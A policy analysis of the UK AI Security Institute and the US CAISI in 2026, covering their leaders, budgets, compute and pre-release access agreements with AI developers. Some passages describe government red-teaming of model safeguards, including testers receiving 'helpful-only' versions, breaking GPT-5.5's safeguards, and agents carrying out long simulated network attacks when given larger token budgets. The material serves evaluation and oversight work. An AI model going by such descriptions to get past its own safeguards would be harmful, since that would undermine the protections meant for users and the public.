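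Even the better version of the ratio is rough, because both official numbers are minimums and the average size is an assumption. Many technical staff do research and may not test a new model all year. A "test" could mean an afternoon of automated questions or several weeks of attacks by specialists, so a falling ratio might mean that the institute was testing each model more thoroughly. The ratio is most useful for comparing one institute with its own past, using the same definitions each time. Nobody can calculate it for the US institute without a headcount.

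### Who has led the institutes

Leadership needs its own record, because a director's departure barely changes the headcount but may change a great deal else.

| Body | Head | Period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ollie Ilott, founding director | To August 2025 | Promoted to interim director general for AI |
| UK | Adam Beaumont, interim director | September 2025 to August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
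| UK | Henry de Zoete, director | From August 2026 | Still in post on 30 November |
| US | Elizabeth Kelly, director | To early 2025 | Resigned after Trump took office |
| US | Not established | Early 2025 to April 2026 | |
| US | Collin Burns, director | Four days in April 2026 | The White House removed him |
| US | Chris Fall, director | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| US | Arvind Raman, acting director | From July 2026 | No permanent successor by the autumn |

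Each body had three heads within about a year, but the details are very different, so counting directors would make the two look more alike than they are. *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* describes Ilott's new job as including responsibility for the institute he had just left. A year later he moved to the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet to lead an AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and he went back there after about eleven months.

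De Zoete had also worked on the institute before. He led the work of setting it up as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role he held until July 2024, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had returned to the department as a part-time adviser in March 2026, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) announced that he and Burnikell would "join the organisation", but Burnikell had worked there since before it took the name AI Safety Institute. On 30 November, the institute's website posted a letter by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, with an introduction that describes both men as its "Directors".

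The American changes were more abrupt. The White House removed Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It is unclear who led the centre before him. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, appears as its representative in slides from NIST (2026) dated 27 March, which is consistent with a vacancy but doesn't prove one.

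Chris Fall was director of CAISI for about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he left at a delicate moment for federal policy. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the outset. If so, such a short stay is not surprising. But the official had a reason to play down the resignation, and *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express) reports that the department gave no public explanation for it.

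NIST (2026) announced on 6 July that Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been confirmed as its head, and two weeks later he was also running the centre. Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Head Topics still found none in the autumn. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Whether the centre had a permanent director by December is unknown.

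### Whether turnover at the top matters

A director's departure may matter little if the technical team stays, because directors don't usually run the tests. The British institute kept growing under an interim director, which gives this view some support. In the United States, two sources told Transformer that the centre was continuing the frontier testing and research it had done since the Biden administration. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. This is fairly good evidence that the team survived Burns's removal. Transformer's report came before Fall resigned, so it doesn't show how the centre coped afterwards.

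Transformer reports that the administration stopped publication of the centre's regular assessments in June, while Fall was still in charge. If so, the lack of a permanent director in the autumn did not cause the stoppage.

The argument is weakest on getting results to people who can act. A team of testers can produce a sound result without a director, but it needs someone senior enough to explain that result to ministers or company executives. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials when the White House was deciding how to respond to the company's Mythos model. Raman is senior enough, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. Filling the vacancy would not be enough by itself, because the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the Mythos decision even with Fall in post.

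Leadership turnover can also affect the technical team by discouraging applicants. A researcher at a frontier company who saw the White House remove Burns after four days might hesitate to apply, particularly if she worked at Anthropic. There is no public evidence on how many people this has deterred. If it has deterred many, the effect will appear later, when the centre struggles to replace specialists who leave.

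In Britain the more important change may be Leung's, although she was never the director. At the end of September 2026 she gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the Prime Minister for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had held the technology post since 2024 and helped build the institute's research programme. She remains available as vice-chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, but no longer manages the technical work day to day. The Cabinet Office said the Prime Minister would get a new adviser, but it named no new chief technology officer. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2024, and research director Chris Summerfield were both in post in June. If they have stayed, the institute can probably cope with her stepping back. Losing either of them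 soon after her would be a more serious warning than another change of director.

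## Following the money and the compute

An institute's budget limits how many specialists it can hire and how long they can run a model. News reports often reduce the budget to one large number, which may cover one year or four and sometimes refers to money that nobody has yet provided.

### From announcement to spending

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | What the institute can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
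| Proposed | The President requests a budget, or a member drafts a bill | Ministers announce a sum | Nothing |
| Authorised | Congress passes a law that permits funding, usually up to a limit | Usually no separate step | Nothing |
| Appropriated | Congress assigns money for one fiscal year | Parliament votes the department's budget | Nothing until its parent body passes the money on |
| Allocated | NIST divides its money among its units | The department divides its budget | The sum allocated |
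| Spent | NIST records its payments | The department reports its actual spending in its accounts | The money has gone |

The $100 million that people often mention for the US centre is only a proposal. Transformer reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise that amount. As of July 2026, they had not introduced it. Even if Congress passed the bill, the centre couldn't hire anyone with the money until Congress also passed an appropriations act providing it, and that act could provide less than $100 million or nothing.

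Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, to give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead blamed a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

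The White House requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. According to IFP, $11 million of this would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The House Appropriations Committee announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) that it had approved its 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28. The bill would cut NIST's overall budget by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Neither the request nor the committee vote provides money unless both chambers pass the same bill and the President signs it.

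### The US centre's $15 million

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The fiscal year began in October 2025, but Trump did not sign the appropriation until 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The centre therefore did not know its full-year funding until almost four months into the year.

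Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI spending but a maximum for the centre's share. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the act, which assigns "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for work through the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million and still comply. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) explains that the other $45 million is for NIST's separate AI research. Counting the full $55 million as the centre's money would make its funding look more than five times as large as the $10 million maximum.

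The centre also has a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. IFP and Transformer add half of the loan to the 2026 appropriation to get "about $15 million" for that year. The equal split is an assumption, since the centre may have drawn more of the loan in one year than in the other. IFP notes that the loan was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice for federal agencies, which is narrower than the centre's whole mission. This work is close enough to the centre's main work to count the loan as funding for it, but unlike an appropriation, the loan may have to be repaid from later budgets.

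The end of the loan could hurt the centre more than the change of name. If its appropriation stayed at $10 million and nothing replaced the loan, its funding fell by a third on 1 October 2026. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the lost $5 million would pay for about 14 people. At the same rate, $15 million would employ about 43 people if the centre spent it on nothing else, which fits the earlier estimate of a staff below 50.

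The centre can also receive money that doesn't appear under its name in an appropriation. IFP estimates that NIST's managers have considerable discretion over about 70% of its main research account of roughly $1.1 billion, and suggests they could move some of it to the centre. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. An assessor should therefore ask NIST for the centre's total spending from all sources.

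### The UK institute's £60 million a year

The best official figures for the UK institute come from DSIT's (2025) planned research budgets. DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to March 2030. It warned that these figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, because it intended to move money between years and programmes.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the £240 million that ministers promised in the 2025 Spending Review. This is the sum of the four years at £60 million, so it covers the institute's annual budget for the years after 2025/26. Mint's *AI oversight* could easily lead a reader to think it is a lump sum on top of that budget, because it reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and also has roughly £66 million a year.

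DSIT described the plan as enough "to maintain current operations", but the planned £60 million is 9% less than the £66 million budget for 2025/26, even before inflation. Part of that budget may have covered one-off costs. If not, the institute would have had to find savings to keep doing the same work. At 2% inflation a year, the £60 million planned for 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million bought in 2026/27.

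The October 2026 Budget changed this outlook. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor included it in the Budget. The announcement gives no period for the institute's funding, though it gives a three-year period for another body's. The new money would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three years from April 2027, or to £90 million if spread over four years from April 2026.

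Other items in the same Budget have similar names, but their money goes to other organisations. They include £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

Research grants don't pay for the institute's own tests, so they should be counted separately from running costs. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the institute's first Challenge Fund under its new name offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. If all £5 million came out of the 2025/26 budget, the institute had £61 million left for staff, compute and everything else, but it is unclear whether the grants came from that budget.

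Actual spending is harder to find than the plans. The institute was a directorate inside DSIT, so the department's totals included its costs. The passages about the institute in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) cover its tests, research and staff but give no spending figure. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the new Burnham government disbanded DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. If the new department's accounts cover only the months after the move, the institute's spending could appear to have been cut. A member of Parliament could avoid this problem by asking for the institute's full-year spending, divided into pay, compute and grants.

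The British years in the table run from April to March and the American years from October to September.

| Year | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Unknown | $10 million appropriated |
| 2024/25 (includes the baseline) | Unknown | $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million of the loan |
| 2025/26 | £66 million planned | $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million of the loan |
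| 2026/27 | £60 million planned, plus any early share of the £120 million | $27 million requested; final appropriation unknown |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year planned, plus a share of the £120 million | Unknown |

None of these figures is confirmed spending. By the thresholds set earlier, the US centre kept its funding until September 2026, because it had about $15 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. If its funding then fell to $10 million, that would be 67% of the baseline before inflation, which counts as "reduced". Leaving the loan out of the baseline would change the result to "kept" with the same $10 million, so assessors need to decide first how to treat the loan. For the UK institute, the strict answer is "unknown" because the baseline year is missing.

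### Is the gap sixfold or eightfold?

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer had reported in July that the UK institute had "almost six times" the centre's funding. The ratios differ because they start from different figures for the US centre, $10 million and $15 million. They imply similar UK budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million.

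The British plans fit both the Associated Press's and Transformer's comparisons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the UK institute's £60 million for 2026/27 is $80.5 million, eight times the US appropriation. Its £66 million for 2025/26 is $88.6 million, or 5.9 times the sum of the appropriation and half the loan. The Associated Press probably used the 2026/27 figure and left out the loan, while Transformer used the 2025/26 figure and included half the loan.

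The US fiscal year 2026 overlaps equally with the two British years, so a fairer comparison uses their average budget of £63 million, or about $84.5 million. That is 5.6 times the centre's $15 million. The change in press reports from six times to eight times therefore isn't evidence that the gap widened between July and November. It may still have widened if the loan ended in September and Congress kept the appropriation at $10 million.

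IFP also compares the two budgets as shares of total government spending, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share. This comparison is a good measure of political priority but a poor one of capacity, because running a test on a model costs roughly the same in London as in Washington. The US centre doesn't need ten times the British budget to do the same work.

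### Where the computing power comes from

Compute needs to be recorded separately from an institute's budget because the budget doesn't cover all of it. If an institute owns a cluster of AI chips, it can test open-weight models on them in private, and an assessor can count the chips. The budget already includes any cloud computing the institute rents, so adding the value of the contract would count the same money twice.

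Many researchers share the national research machines, so the useful figure for the UK institute would be the number of hours reserved for it. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025, and the Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the national AI Research Resource, but neither fact shows how much compute the institute can use.

Developers can also give an institute credits to use their models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is giving it in cash. Those credits are for the lab, not the AI Security Institute. Their value depends on prices the companies set, and an institute that relies on such credits depends on the companies whose models it tests.

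There doesn't appear to be a public total for either institute's compute.

### How a small compute budget hides what a model can do

The UK institute published its own research on this problem, *More compute, more capability*, in July 2026. The paper is about AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Evaluators normally stop an agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institute's staff raised those limits and measured how much the scores improved.

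*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the technical paper behind the briefing. Its main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working memory filled up, it replaced earlier steps with a summary. The paper also reuses earlier results from two of the institute's cyber tests.

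An attempt counts as a success at a given token budget if the model submits a correct answer within that budget. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The same model then scores 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 80% with a budget of 50 million.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in percentage points |
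|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The effect depends on the test. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The institute's briefing gives a larger figure for software, a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Much of that rise occurs within the token limits that evaluators already use for these two software benchmarks, so the table shows little further gain.

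The cyber results matter more for a security institute. The agent solved about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks only when it had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The evaluator records a failure, although the agent may have been making good progress when it ran out.

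The token limit can badly distort a common measure of progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. The institute used 80% reliability on its cyber tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

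These results warrant caution. Under this scoring method, a higher limit can never lower a score, because one correct answer is enough even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, most scores fell, but extra compute had similar effects. In the cyber tests, the model also received feedback on whether it had succeeded. That is realistic for hacking, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for an unsolved mathematics problem.

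*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a separate study of security agents, supports part of the finding. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget, but unevenly. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some other models. Higher-cost agents often kept searching after they had missed the crucial clue. Extra compute therefore seems to help most when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes.

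An institute whose budget covers only 2.5 million tokens per task could tell ministers that the best models can carry out two-hour attacks when they can actually carry out 14-hour ones. This could happen even if its staff were excellent and its method was sound by 2024 standards. Different token limits may also explain a fall in scores between two reports, or a difference between the British and American results for the same model.

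### Estimating compute when there is no figure

We can roughly estimate the cost of a test from published token limits. The UK institute's set of 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost about $89,000. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it would cost about $4,400. The real cost would be lower because successful attempts end early.

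IFP's cost model sets compute at 8% of spending on staff and overheads. If the US centre divided its $15 million in the same proportions, it would have about $1 million a year for compute. At the invented price, that would pay for running this one set of tasks on 11 models, with nothing left for biology, safeguards or research. Free access from developers would greatly reduce the cost, so the calculation shows only that the centre could afford the higher limits for a few models and that using them routinely would be expensive.

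Cloud contracts in public procurement records and hours awarded on national supercomputers can help when no total is available. The most useful evidence is whether test scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped. If scores had levelled off, the institute probably had enough compute for that test. If they were still rising, the result shows only the minimum the model can do, though the institute may have stopped for reasons other than money. The UK institute now tests frontier models at several token limits and is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Outsiders can't make the same check on the US centre's latest work while its assessments remain unpublished.

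## Checking whether access agreements are kept

Compute is of little use for testing a closed model unless the developer supplies the model. The public usually hears about an access agreement when it is signed, but an assessor also needs to know what the parties agreed to and whether the developer has supplied any models since.

### What an agreement can promise

"Early access" could mean six weeks with an unprotected version of a model or one afternoon with the ordinary chatbot. The table lists the terms that determine what access an institute gets. Its last column shows what the US centre disclosed about its own agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026).

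| Term | What to ask | What the US centre disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Does the agreement cover every frontier model, including those for selected partners only? | Covers models before public release; no list |
| Time | How many days do testers get before release? | No minimum given |
| Safeguards | Do testers get the model with its safeguards, without them, or both? | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove them |
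| Technical detail | Can testers see the model's reasoning, and which filter blocked a request? | "Information-sharing", without details |
| Classified testing | Can testers use secret information on secure computers? | Yes |
| Other testers | Who else in government may take part? | Evaluators from across government |
| Publication | Who decides what to publish, and when? | Not disclosed |
| Exit | How much notice must either side give? | Not disclosed |

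The safeguards term matters because a protected model refuses many dangerous requests. A tester who has only that version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Developers can solve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer without refusing. But testing that version reveals little about the safeguards on the public model, so a full test needs both versions.

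Technical detail about a chatbot's layers of protection saves testers time. The model itself may refuse, a separate filter called a classifier may block the answer, or a monitoring system may flag the conversation. Testers who see only an error message have to guess which layer stopped them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that when the UK institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it helpful-only versions and the safety monitor's written reasoning. The firm also says live signals from classifiers helped government testers find more sophisticated flaws.

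Testers also need time with the version that the developer will release. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute's experts broke through them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the government had no result of its own to check this against. Even a month with the earlier version would not have shown whether the final safeguards worked. A better agreement would give the institute a set number of days to retest after the last change to the safeguards.

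### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements covered access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST said at the time that the institute would also suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Each company supplied a model for joint testing within about three months.

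The agreement with OpenAI remained in use after the June 2025 renaming. Burges Salmon says the centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July. The centre must have had enough access to attack it, though the firm's summary doesn't show that the centre had this access before the launch.

By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Officials said the new versions reflected instructions from the Commerce Secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, but the centre did not disclose which clauses had changed. A renegotiation could widen access, for example by allowing classified tests, or narrow it by dropping research that the administration disliked.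 Finding out would require a clause-by-clause comparison of the old and new texts, and the obvious first step is a freedom of information request for both.

On 5 May the centre also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers from two to five. The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. So at least one developer had recently given it a model before release, which the agreements alone would not show. The centre didn't name these models, and the total seems to include tests made after release, so the figure doesn't show how many models developers supplied early.

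Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that Reuters found an error message in its place, and that the link later redirected to the centre's home page. The department and the White House did not respond to Reuters' questions. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article that also appears in Hindustan Times, offers a possible explanation. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security.

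If that account is right, the White House objected to the timing of the publicity, and the agreements may have been unaffected, since deleting a web page doesn't cancel a contract or a memorandum. The Journal's sources also said the centre was still evaluating models internally, as Transformer's sources did in July. But the centre could have done all of that testing on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No company or official seems to have publicly confirmed whether the three new agreements stayed in force. They probably did, and the best proof would be a test, dated after 11 May, of a Google, Microsoft or xAI model.

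### The British agreements

Britain's arrangement began as a promise at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers and governments agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The joint tests of late 2024 are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI acted on that promise for at least one model each.

Written agreements accumulated after that. Beaumont lists memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. In addition, DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 report agreements with developers, Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum, and Microsoft reached an agreement with the institute in 2026. The number of agreements doesn't by itself show how much access the institute has, because a research memorandum may let staff study a developer's existing models without guaranteeing access to the next one before release, and a developer can supply a model early without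 any memorandum.

The institute's access was most impressive in April 2026. According to Transformer, Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and limited it to American organisations and the UK institute. Even CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reportedly lacked access. Five months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States.

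Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The policy may therefore be older than the report, and the institute could still have received some models before release, after the American review.

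The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September gives 40 days, though the White House request may not have been Anthropic's reason for withholding that model. Both figures are well short of the six months that would count as a lasting loss.

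Even a short interruption can leave a permanent gap in the record, because a pre-release test can't be done after release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the institute had not tested these three models by then, the October reversal came too late for it to test them before release.

### Testing for use

To show that a developer kept an agreement, an assessor needs dated evidence that the institute had access to a named model before its release. The time available for testing runs from the first day testers could use the model to the release date.

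Many models now have two release dates, one for selected partners and one for the public. Suppose testers receive a model on 3 March, partners receive it on 17 March, and the public receives it on 31 March. The testers have 14 days before anyone outside can misuse the model and 28 days before everyone can. If the developer changes the safeguards on 28 March, the testers have only three days with the final version before the public release. All three numbers are worth recording because a press office may make the institute look well or badly treated by choosing which one to cite.

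The date a test was published doesn't reliably show when an institute got access to the model. For example, the joint testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place before the model's release, but AISI posted the results four weeks after it.

Readers can also mistake another government office's access for the institute's. In June 2026 the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). teiss reports that OpenAI said it had presented its plans and the model's capabilities to the government before launch. That presentation is not evidence that the centre's staff tested the model. The government's later review of GPT-6 Astra should not be credited to the centre either, unless a source names it as the reviewer.

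#### An American case: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) says that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that the centre "seems to have tested the model itself days before it was taken offline". Though hedged, this is evidence that the centre had access to a named model from a leading developer a year after its first renaming.

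Anthropic published its system card for the two models on 9 June, three days before the order. If the models went on sale at about the same time, a test "days before" the shutdown could have begun before the release, on 7 June, or after it, on 10 June. Transformer also found that the system card lists vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute but none discovered by the US centre. The centre may have received the models too late, its findings may have been secret, or it may have found nothing new. The case therefore counts as one in which access was used, but it doesn't establish that access came before release.

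A member of Congress could find out whether the agreements are being kept by asking the Commerce Department when the centre's staff first used each model, and whether they had a version with reduced safeguards. The answers would not help an attacker.

#### A British case: GPT-6 Astra

De Zoete told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in September that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. His statement is specific about the model, the tester and the timing. It also deserves more weight than a press release because he would face consequences for misleading Parliament.

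There is also some evidence about the depth of access. In late September the institute published results from a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This means OpenAI had removed at least one layer of protection for the testers. The letter and the published results both come from the institute, so they are not independent of each other. Neither includes the number of days of access, so outsiders cannot judge whether the institute had time to finish its tests and repeat them on the final version.

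De Zoete also wrote in his letter that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". A range can leave some models out, so the institute could test Astra, miss Mythos 5.1, and still fit this description.

| Model | Institute | Access before release | Days | Known depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK | Yes | Unknown | Safeguards tested, but not properly in their final form |
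| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | US | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK | No | 0 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK | Yes | Unknown | Cyber classifiers switched off |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026) | UK | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models but named only Google's Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either company had resumed supplying models. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The institute was testing it before it became widely available,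 but perhaps after the first customers had it.

By the thresholds set earlier, British access counts as "kept" if at least two leading developers supply models before release with time to test them. In September, OpenAI met the first part of that condition by supplying a model before release. Whether a second developer has done so depends on which release date the assessor uses for Argon, unless Anthropic has since supplied a model. American access has to be recorded as "unknown". Five developers have signed agreements, and the centre had unreleased models by May, but no named model from 2026 has a date showing that the centre received it before release.

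### How fragile voluntary access is

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK institute can no longer count on its privileged access to models, and that only legislation could give it the power to demand them. They think it should rely less on pre-release testing and do more to build up Britain's private testing industry and research on new threats.

Events in June showed that a developer's goodwill isn't enough to guarantee testers access. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. On its face, it applied to British testers too, whatever Anthropic wanted. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

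Others reply that developers have their own reasons to keep the arrangement going. Government testers find faults that the companies would rather fix before a criminal exploits them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK institute as saying of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." Davies is describing his own team's usefulness, but Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, has made a similar point about the US centre. She said it offers scientific and national security expertise that complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. A company can't easily buy that expertise, since some of what governments know about weapons is secret.

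Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the American government's review of Astra a "productive process". The Journal's sources said OpenAI had also lobbied the administration to preserve the US centre's power, and the company publicly called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI wants government testing to continue, because lobbying takes effort and a company that disliked the tests could have stayed quiet while the White House weakened the centre.

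OpenAI's motives may be mixed, however. In June, the alternative to the centre was a process run by security officials, who might have held up releases for longer. OpenAI could prefer the centre partly because it can't delay releases. Discussing GPT-5.6, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. The incentive to cooperate is probably strongest when a test finds faults that engineers can fix in a week. It is much weaker when an accurate result would force the company to give up a launch, which is also when the public most needs the test.

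The reply is good on developers but does little to answer the worry about Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same reasons to work with the British institute in late September as in August, and the White House asked them to stop anyway. Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, accepted the point when Bloomberg asked how long the reversal would last, saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

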